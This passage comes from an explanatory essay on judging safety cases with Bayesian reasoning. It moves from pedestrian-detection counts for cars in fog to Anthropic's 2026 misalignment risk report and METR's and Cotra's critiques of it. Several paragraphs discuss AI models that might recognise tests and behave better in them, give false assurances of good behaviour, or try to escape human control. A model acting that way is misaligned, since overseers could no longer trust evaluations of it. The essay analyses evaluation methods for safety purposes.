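| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

For fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate starts at 50% before any data. The 22 cases move it to $(5+1)/(22+2)$, or 25%. With so few cases, the choice of prior still matters. A very pessimistic prior gives 21.7% and a very optimistic one gives 28.3%, whereas the daytime figure hardly changes with the prior.

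When the car's conditions are uncertain, CUBICS can divide a single observation between the possible conditions. If the system assigns 80% probability to fog at dawn and 20% to a clear day, a missed person adds 0.8 of a failure to the fog record and 0.2 to the clear-day record. The expected success rate in fog then falls from 25% to 24.2%, while the clear-day rate stays at 65.0%. Misidentifying the conditions is more harmful than being uncertain about them. When Herd and colleagues assigned clear-day results to the small fog record, the network soon looked much better in fog than it was.

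They place the foggy case among those where performance looks adequate but needs more testing, though their own counts suggest that it is already inadequate. If the true rate were 65% and the 22 cases were independent, the probability of finding five people or fewer would be below 1 in 10,000. People in the same photograph are not independent cases, so the evidence is somewhat weaker, but a safety case should treat performance in fog as a known weakness until better data show otherwise.

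An assessor of a frontier model could divide the record of use in the same way, by the kind of task and how much access the model has. A million harmless conversations with the public would then add little to the record for agents that work on the developer's own computers. METR's clean record came from public use, and Anthropic later argued that use inside the company is more likely to cause catastrophic harm than use outside it.

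### A real assessment of a frontier model

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in its case about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Several of the claims are graded in words. One is that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support it: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the actual training process, and an alignment assessment, which tests for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic grades such misalignment "unlikely" based on two of these lines and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two.

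The combined grade is stronger than the grade for any of the four lines of evidence, which is reasonable only if they have separate weaknesses. A model that recognized tests and behaved better in them could weaken more than one of these lines. METR raised this concern about the alignment assessment in March, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of the August report.

METR's best guess in October was that the risk in this case was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made METR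 think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An assessor can consistently accept a safety case's conclusion while rejecting much of its argument. Suppose, for illustration, that she starts out 90% sure the risk is low, and that the developer's methods would give a reassuring result 95% of the time when it is low. If they would also give that result 70% of the time when the risk is high, seeing it raises her confidence only to 92%. If they would do so just 5% of the time, her confidence rises to 99%. She therefore needs to know how often the methods would miss a high risk.

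The case did not rest mainly on the models' stated confidence, since none of its eight claims or their subclaims concerns how sure the models say they are. The report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, but it comes after the overall judgement and outside the numbered claims. A model's assurance that it behaves well would be weak evidence, because a misaligned model could have reason to give the same assurance.

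Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR's main reason for agreeing is the models' limited capability, which resembles the inability argument in the cyber case and weakens as models improve. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers, who had extensive access to non-public data, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If limited capability stops being a good reason, the case will depend more on the evidence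 about alignment and safeguards that the October review found inadequate.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can yet verify such cases. She works with METR but writes in her own name, and argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can judge it themselves. Her objection also applies to percentages, because 95% confidence in a claim that nobody knows how to test is no easier to check than "very unlikely".
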